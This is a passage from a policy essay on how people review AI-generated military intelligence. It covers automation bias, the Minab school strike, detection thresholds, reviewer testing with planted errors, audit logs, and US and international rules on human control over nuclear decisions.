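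Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it agreed with them and to set it aside when it didn't. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. Few groups recalled stopping to ask what the model's assumptions were or how they would detect an error in its output. Participants also noticed that authority went to whoever spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. These findings are participants' reflections, and Pogrebna and Paul do not give a measured difference between the three rounds. Participants included former military advisers and policy professionals, but there is no sign that they included serving ministers or generals.

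The two studies are compatible if senior people distrust AI in general but question it less when it agrees with them. That would make their review a poor safeguard, because a leader like Yuri Andropov, who already believed an attack was coming, would examine a reassuring report closely and let an alarming one through.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American air strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI.

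The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the base, and that satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

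Planners at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines imagery and other intelligence. They apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the planners were relying on the software for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for providing.

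The published reporting does not show that an AI chose the school in Minab, and Central Command's commander said that people kept the final authority over targets. Minab is therefore a warning about human review, because people passed a record that was years out of date. Catching the mistake required no understanding of machine learning, and a recent photograph might have been enough. A senior official who saw only the words "Revolutionary Guards facility" would probably have approved the target too.

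The details still come mainly from unnamed officials. The Pentagon said its investigation was continuing, and it had not released its report by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times reported that officials intended to hold the report until at least after the November elections. The full report could change the account of what the reviewers knew and how much time they had.

### Thirty-five hours of flags

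Careful review takes time. In the earlier example, software searched a million tiles for 50 launchers and produced 1,047 flags, of which about 47 were real. At two minutes each, the flags take

1,047 × 2 = 2,094 minutes,

or about 35 hours. The false ones account for roughly 33 of those hours.

Suppose a somewhat better version of the software has a stricter setting that detects 80% of launchers and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other tiles. That setting produces 40 correct flags and 100 false ones, and one analyst can review all 140 in under five hours. But it misses 10 of the 50 launchers, where the looser setting missed two or three.

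| Setting | Flags | Time at two minutes each | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 1,047 | About 35 hours | 2 or 3 |
| 80% detected, 0.01% false alarms | 140 | Under 5 hours | 10 |

The stricter setting saves about 30 hours of analysts' time but misses seven or eight launchers, so finding each extra launcher takes about four hours. That may be too long on a quiet day, but in a crisis it would be very little time for a launcher, and 20 analysts could clear the longer list in under two hours.

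Senior officials should choose the threshold, because the right setting depends on how much a missed launcher matters at the time. This is probably a more useful decision for them to make than approving individual flags. They can settle it in advance and list the events that reopen it, as with the standing permissions for drone patrols. They should also be able to reject both rows and pay for more analysts or a second sensor.

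In their opinion essay *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) similarly argue that as software ranks and filters more of the information, the person at the end of the process turns from a decision-maker into a supervisor, and human authority shifts to the people who design and authorise the system. They worry that nobody will then know who is responsible. Making a named senior official responsible for the threshold would deal with part of that problem.

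### Which items must go up

If a senior official receives every finding, she will read none of them properly, so somebody has to list which ones need her review. The AI's score alone is a poor guide, since a wrong finding can have a high score. It makes more sense to choose findings by the actions they would lead to, such as a change in nuclear alert, a drone sent towards a border, or a public accusation against another state.

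*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests further tests. It advises commanders to ask whether a system is working within the scope for which its developers tested it, and how often someone updates its data. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different. The paper also recommends extra scrutiny of predictions about people, which are much harder to check than the path of a ballistic missile. Under these rules, a finding would go to senior review if it came from untested conditions or forecast an enemy's behaviour. It would also go to review if it depended on a record that nobody had checked for, say, a year, a rule that might have stopped the Minab target.

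Any list has a drawback because someone at a lower level decides what fits it, as planners did when they rated the USS Pueblo's mission as minimal risk. Sending the official a few randomly chosen unlisted items would partly remedy this. At five a week, the official would see 260 a year. If 2% of unlisted items belonged on the list, about five of those 260 would be missorted, which should be enough to show that something was wrong with the sorting.

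### A human judgement before the machine's score

A reviewer who sees the AI's rating, "launcher, 94%", before she looks at the picture may look only for a launcher. An agency can hide the rating until she has written down what she sees and how sure she is. She then has a view of her own to defend, and the agency can measure how often reviewers change their minds after they see the rating and whether the changes were improvements.

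Kahn and colleagues also had participants give a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Because everyone did this in the same order, the experiment can't show whether answering first prevents errors. Answering first might even cause some errors, because a person who has committed to an answer in writing may refuse to change it when the machine is right.

The method is also less independent than it looks, because a reviewer who knows the software chose a picture also knows that it found something. Mixing in pictures that the software did not flag would fix this, but it would add to the reviewer's work. In the launcher example, 100 extra pictures would take over three hours to review, which is practical for a sample of flags but not for every flag.

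A senior official can do something similar without looking at pictures. Before she opens an assessment about the missile garrison, she can write one line on what she expects to read and what would change her mind. An attack alarm would leave no time for this, so she could record each morning how likely she thinks an attack is that day. If an alarm came, her staff would have an estimate that it had not influenced. This would take a minute a day, though many officials would probably stop after a quiet month.

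### Sources and rejected explanations

At Minab, the most useful thing a reviewer could have seen was the date when somebody last checked the underlying evidence. The first page of any machine-supported finding should therefore show that date, how many independent sources support the finding, and which other explanation came closest. For the nine empty sheds, the page might say that analysts considered a move to the repair yard and rejected it because no trucks had arrived there. An official could then question that reasoning if, for example, she knew that the yard had moved last year.

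The people Hughes and colleagues interviewed were less keen on such detail. Most thought a finished assessment usually needs to say only that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for judging its accuracy. This is partly reasonable, since details about one tool can lead readers to give it too much weight, but it leaves the senior reader with nothing to check. Hughes and colleagues themselves recommend a plain text for everyone and technical information for those who ask. That seems right, provided the plain text keeps the date and the rejected explanation.

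Explanations can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the better designs made people verify the machine's output themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. A language model's fluent explanation of why it rejected the repair yard might persuade an official without giving her anything to verify. The page should name the evidence and let her open it.

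An agent's identity may have to stay hidden even from a minister, but the page can still show that two reports came from the same agent.

### Who can stop the work

One named official should have the power to stop a finding from going further or to ask for more evidence. When a committee approves something, each member can assume that another one checked it, and Lord Butler's review of the Iraq intelligence blamed no one in particular. Naming one official also helps prevent the most confident speaker in the room from deciding by default, a habit that the workshop participants described.

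The official may become a bottleneck or make the same mistake every time. She may also become a scapegoat if she has the title but no staff. The British officials in the exercise thought it essential to have a technical expert in the room, so the post should come with one. The official should be able to stop a text but not rewrite it, for the same reasons that apply to any leader who wants to edit an assessment. She should not work for whoever commissioned the search, because stopping it would mean telling her own boss he was wrong.

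Requests for more evidence need a limit, or a nervous official can delay a decision indefinitely. She might be allowed one request per finding, after which she must decide by a set date.

### When time runs out, or the official is away

Every checkpoint needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Without one, the people waiting will make up their own, probably under pressure. The right rule depends on which mistake would be harder to undo:

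| Decision waiting | If nobody answers in time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another satellite picture of the garrison | The satellite takes it | Very little |
| A drone patrol near the border | The drone stays on the ground | Nobody sees what happened that night |
| An urgent assessment for the head of government | Staff send it, marked "not reviewed" | A hurried leader may miss the mark |
| A new site on a target list | The site stays off the list | A real launcher may survive for longer |
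| Retaliation after an attack warning | Nobody launches | An enemy gains by cutting the leader's communications |

The last row is the hardest. Some participants in the European Leadership Network workshop argued that in a nuclear crisis, acting too slowly could be as dangerous as acting too aggressively. They also recognised that leaders who fear being caught unprepared may overreact to a false signal. A rule that silence means no launch protects better against false alarms, but a government that doubts its forces or leaders would survive an attack will be tempted to choose the opposite rule.

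Officials are also sometimes unreachable because they are asleep, flying or ill. If an official and her deputy are each unreachable one night in 20, both will be unreachable one night in 400. This assumes that their absences are independent, which they aren't when both attend the same summit.

A deputy may also decide differently, as two did over the proposed U-2 flight to China in 1964. Such disagreement is useful on a committee, but it would be harmful if staff could choose whether to telephone the official or the deputy. Only one person should hold the power at any moment, and the time of each handover should be recorded. The deputy also needs the same briefings as the official, because someone who hears about the subject only when telephoned at night is likely to approve whatever he is asked to.

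### A log that others can check

Butler's committee could work from drafts and minutes, but a log for machine-supported findings should contain more. It should record the software version and threshold used, what the reviewer saw, what she wrote before seeing the score, what she decided, and how long she took. If someone approved 200 flags at three seconds each, an auditor can tell that nobody examined them.

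The auditors should come from outside the agency's line of command, such as an inspector general or the staff of a parliamentary committee with the right clearances. They also need to track what happens to corrections. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site was already in a kind of log, but the people preparing the strike never received it. An auditor could take 50 such corrections each year and check whether each reached the database that planners use.

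Logs can make officials less candid. An official who expects an inquiry may write cautious reasons in the log and give her real ones by telephone. A detailed record of what a government doubted would also be valuable to a foreign spy. Keeping the log on a separate network and showing auditors only samples would reduce the espionage risk. Getting officials to log their real reasons is harder, and they will probably still give some of them by telephone whatever the rules say.

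### Testing the review with planted errors

An agency can test directly whether a reviewer catches mistakes by giving her findings that contain known errors. A small test team takes old findings whose truth it knows and alters them. It might put a new date on an old photograph, present one agent's story as two reports, or label a decoy as a launcher. The team mixes these into her normal work, perhaps one in every 20 items, without telling her which they are. It counts how many she stops and afterwards explains the ones she missed.

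The team must also include surprising findings that are true, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. No planted item may leave the review stage. In November 1979 a simulated attack reached the live screens at NORAD, so a separate program should stop anyone from sending a test item on. Even that is too risky for attack warning, where officers should take the test on a simulator.

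A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her observed catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. She could be missing nearly two errors in three, or fewer than one in five. If she caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

No minister will take 200 tests. If she reviews ten items a week and one in 20 is planted as a test, she will see about 26 tests a year. An agency can pool several officials' results to judge the procedure as a whole, but it should be cautious about ranking the officials, because two equally good reviewers could easily score 12 and 15 out of 20.

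Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, since the test team can plant only mistakes it has thought of. People who know about the tests will probably look harder, so occasional tests would overstate the usual catch rate, but that extra care is also a reason to run the tests all the time. Senior officials may find the tests insulting, or resent spending time on false papers during a busy week. They would find it harder to refuse if the head of government took the test first.

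### What a low override rate means

Agencies can much more easily count how often reviewers overturn the machine. Suppose they overturn 1% of its findings. A supplier may present this as proof that the software is excellent, and a critic may say that the reviewers are asleep. The number fits both claims. If reviewers never overturn a correct finding, then

override rate = error rate × catch rate.

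If a machine is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch every error, the override rate is 1%. The rate is also 1% if the machine is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch one error in ten, but then 9% of all findings are wrong and still pass review.

Planted errors help to separate the two. If reviewers catch 60% of them, an override rate of 1% implies that the machine is wrong about 1.7% of the time and that about 0.7% of findings are errors that reviewers miss. If the test used only 20 planted errors, the share of missed errors could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.8%. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, so the true share may well be higher.

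A change in the override rate can still be a useful signal. If it falls from 5% to 0.5% in a year while the software and its targets stay the same, the reviewers are probably checking less carefully. If it falls just after an upgrade, the software may have improved, and a new set of planted errors would help show whether it had or the reviewers had become less careful. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting a few good findings.

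## Laws and policies that require human judgement

Planting errors to test reviewers is voluntary, so an agency can stop when it is busy. From October 2024 to June 2026, a White House policy required American agencies to carry out some human checks. President Trump has since withdrawn it. Most of the remaining public rules, in the United States and elsewhere, concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

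### The American framework of October 2024

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the Biden administration's rules for AI in military and intelligence systems. Two of its prohibitions concerned the intelligence chain. Agencies could not send out analysis based solely on AI output unless they adequately warned readers of this. They also could not use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

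An agency could send out analysis that no person had worked on if it attached a warning. But any AI that was the sole means of producing and distributing finished analysis counted as "high impact". Before using such a system, an agency had to describe how it might fail, check the quality of its data, test it in realistic conditions and conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate it where practicable. The agency also had to train the operators, take steps against automation bias, establish who was accountable and give senior leaders a way to approve risky uses.

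These duties were sensible but loose. They set no maximum false alarm rate and no minimum share of errors that reviewers had to catch. An agency could probably have met the duty on automation bias with a short training course, which might not have helped much. Each agency also judged for itself whether a system was high impact.

The prohibitions also had a gap, because they applied only to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing what they forbade. An agency that meant to keep its analysts in the loop but gave them three seconds per item had arguably complied.

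The rules on waivers were stricter. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the head of the department and the President's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not use a waiver to permit a prohibited use.

### What "informing" covered

Executing a nuclear decision covers the steps after the President decides, from encoding the order to launching the missiles. Informing the decision covers earlier steps, such as judging a warning and briefing the President.

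A system with no people between the satellite and the leader's desk could comply with a promise to keep humans involved in making and executing the decision, but not with a promise to keep them involved in informing it. This is why the word "informing" mattered so much for the intelligence chain.

The framework did not define how early in the warning process its requirement for human judgement applied. The requirement could be read as protecting only the jobs of the officers who judge a warning and brief the President, or as covering every step at which a mistake could change what the President hears, including the choice of a detection threshold.

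Nobody could apply the broad reading literally. NGA's software makes millions of detections a day, and looking at just one million of them for a second each would take

1,000,000 / 3,600 ≈ 278 hours,

or about 35 analysts working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. A second is also too short to judge anything. A workable rule would have named a few steps that need a person, such as setting the threshold, deciding whether a finding goes out as a warning, and checking a merged result against the separate sensors.

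### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It rescinds Biden's main memorandum on the subject "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the October 2024 framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out his memorandum.

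The public text has no clause on nuclear weapons. Agencies also no longer have to tell readers when a report is based solely on AI output, so NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label now seems to be voluntary.

The new memorandum keeps the principle of accountability, but in a narrower form than it first appears. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for meeting "these obligations", which in context means the bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and the duty to respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy. The passage doesn't mention a false report about another country's missiles. Officers have other duties that cover such a report, but the memorandum doesn't add to them.

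It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. This works fairly well for software that points satellites, since an operator who notices a bad choice can redirect the camera. It works less well for an attack warning, because the President may act before anyone notices the error.

Much was left to later documents. A policy for governing AI in national security systems, a revised directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Standard testing methods, a joint strategy on AI risk and a training curriculum were due within 120 days, by 3 October. There is no public sign that any has appeared, though agencies may have finished some without announcing it.

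The public text says only that the annex will address "sensitive national security issues". The annex could contain a nuclear rule as strict as the old one. A secret rule can bind the officers who know of it, but it can't reassure Moscow or Beijing, and an analyst who has never seen it can't cite it when refusing to send something out.

Part of the old framework may return through the governance policy, which should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules have their own category for high-impact AI. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes how the Department of Homeland Security used it in a directive revised in September 2026. The directive also covers the department's intelligence staff, and its high-impact category includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on "strategic assets", among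 other things.

But the same directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that a waiver doesn't need independent review, notice to Congress or an expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told FedScoop for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. He has a point, especially because the withdrawal of the 2024 framework leaves less government-wide policy to limit waivers.

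### Supporters and critics

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* argues that Biden's memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The worry about suppliers is reasonable, since a warning system with only one supplier is vulnerable if that company fails or withdraws. Slow approval is also harmful if it leaves analysts with software that misses launchers a newer model would find.

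*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate, fairly favourable assessments by two former officials, who both want Congress involved. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, with testing inside government and assurance written into contracts. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, sees more continuity than change because both presidents' policies keep humans responsible, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out.

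The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, disagrees. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the old framework prohibited particular uses and listed minimum practices, while the new memorandum does neither. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is more neutral but makes a similar criticism. It says the memorandum has strong accountability language but weak enforcement, with no dedicated body or reporting requirement to back its civil liberties promises.

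Horowitz is probably right about the principle and EPIC is probably right about the instructions, which matter more to the people doing the work. Under the framework, an analyst whose boss told her to send out an unlabelled machine-generated report could cite a specific prohibition, but now she can only remind him that he is accountable.

The memorandum also makes it harder for suppliers to impose their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the company sued after the administration tried to stop agencies from using Claude. Under Trump's memorandum, no supplier may be able to disable or materially change a mission-critical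 system without the government's approval. This rule is defensible because voters didn't choose the supplier, and a company that could switch off a warning system in a crisis would itself be a danger. But limits must then come from the government, which has just withdrawn its most specific ones.

### What Congress and older directives require

Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. A President can't cancel this statement by memorandum. But it is only a statement of policy, and it covers how a decision is carried out without mentioning the information behind it.

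Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the main analytic standards for written assessments. The 2015 text requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An agency that publishes machine-written analysis should still have to meet these standards, which would help readers judge how much evidence supports a finding.

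However, the standards predate today's language models and don't directly address whether a person must write or review the text. A model can easily produce a page with a source description, a confidence level and a rejected alternative without anyone judging any of it.

A separate 2023 directive on weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP. The requirement covers the weapon but not the intelligence record that put a target on the list, which was the weak point at Minab. Small Wars Journal expected that the revised directive might relax the requirement for non-lethal systems. Those could include reconnaissance drones.

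Targeting doctrine seems to be moving in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision that foresees future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

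### What nuclear states have promised

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a useful commitment for two rivals to make, but it covers only the decision, so either country could automate everything before that point without breaking the commitment.

Britain and France have gone further, promising human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", nearly the same wording as in the American framework. The United States made this promise with them in a 2022 paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It does not appear to have publicly withdrawn from that paper, so its promise about informing decisions may still formally stand, though Trump's officials haven't repeated it in the new memorandum.

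The Anglo-French and Sino-American statements appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico. It demands that states maintain human control and oversight of their nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming this and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The committee vote earlier that autumn was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

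No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Six voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, and the other three nuclear-armed states abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

| State | Vote in December 2025 | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Control over the decision (2024); "informing and executing" (2022) |
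| Britain and France | Against | "Informing and executing" |
| Russia | Against | No pledge as specific is publicly known |
| Israel and North Korea | Against | No pledge as specific is publicly known |
| China | Abstained | Control over the decision (2024) |
| India | Abstained | Humans should take the decision (2026) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | General warnings about military AI without human control |

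Britain and France opposed the demand even though it was close to their own promise. One likely reason is that it applies to whole command and communications systems, where much routine work may already be automatic. The resolution also begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which few nuclear states are willing to endorse. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation attacked a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime".

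General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and this one has changed little so far. The subject was on the Assembly's agenda again in 2026. On 19 October an Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. The United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules are looking to a summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The Assembly doesn't appear to have held a second vote on nuclear command yet.

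In December 2026, 75 states at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear powers to keep their arsenals entirely under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

### Which steps the rules protect

| Step | Public rules and pledges | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
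| Collection | American agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance | Whether software may send a sensor towards foreign nuclear forces without asking anyone |
| Rating | American systems must be reliable and controllable; standard tests were due in October 2026 | Who sets the threshold, and how many errors are acceptable |
| Assessment | American and British standards for independent, well-sourced analysis | Whether a person must review the text, and whether readers learn that nobody did |
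| Warning | British and French pledges on "informing", and the 2022 American one; the UN resolution | Which actions count as critical |
| Launch | The American act for fiscal 2025; the 2024 statement with China; British, French and Indian pledges; the UN resolution | Whether the leader's information came from anyone who had judged it |

Nuclear launch has the most rules requiring human judgement, while collecting and rating intelligence have the fewest, even though software already does much of that work. This is understandable. Hardly anyone wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, so a government gives up little by promising to prevent it, whereas limits on processing would slow down agencies' daily work.

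Suppose software detects nine empty sheds at the missile garrison, rates the finding at 94% and sends a drone towards the border, where the other side shoots it down. None of the AI rules in the table clearly requires a person to have approved the flight or checked the rating. Older procedures for sensitive missions might have required approval, if anyone had applied them to software. The pledges would become relevant only when somebody prepared to warn the President, and by then the lost drone would already be part of the crisis.

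### Why promises about processing are hard to check

Missile silos are large and stay in one place, so the other side can count them in satellite photographs. Software that rates intelligence is a file, which a technician can replace in minutes without anyone outside the building seeing a difference.

If Washington and Beijing promised each other that a person would review every AI finding about the other's missiles before it reached a leader, each would struggle to verify that the other kept the promise. Inspectors could visit a processing centre and see an analyst at every desk, but they couldn't tell whether the real work happened elsewhere or whether the analysts approved each finding in three seconds after the inspectors left.

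A review log might settle the matter, but no government would show one to a rival. The log would reveal which launchers the software had found and which it had missed. The detection threshold is just as sensitive, because a rival that knew the threshold could keep testing its camouflage until the score fell below it.

Cryptography could help a little. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After a crisis, it could show the file to a trusted third party to prove that it was unchanged. That wouldn't prove that the software was running at the time, or that anybody had read its output.

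The temptation to cheat makes the problem worse. A leader who promises to keep the launch decision for herself gives up little, so others can believe her without much inspection. But faster processing could help a state find its opponent's launchers first, so each side would have a reason to break limits on such processing and to suspect the other of doing the same.

A government can check its own agencies much more easily, because inspectors general and congressional staff with clearances can examine secret software and logs. The easiest rule to audit would be the one Trump withdrew, which required a warning on reports based solely on AI output. If an inspector took 100 such reports at random and all of them carried the warning, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such reports lacked it, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05. To draw the sample, she would need records of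 how each report was made, because an AI report without the warning looks like any other. Congress would have to require agencies to keep those records as well as to include the warning.
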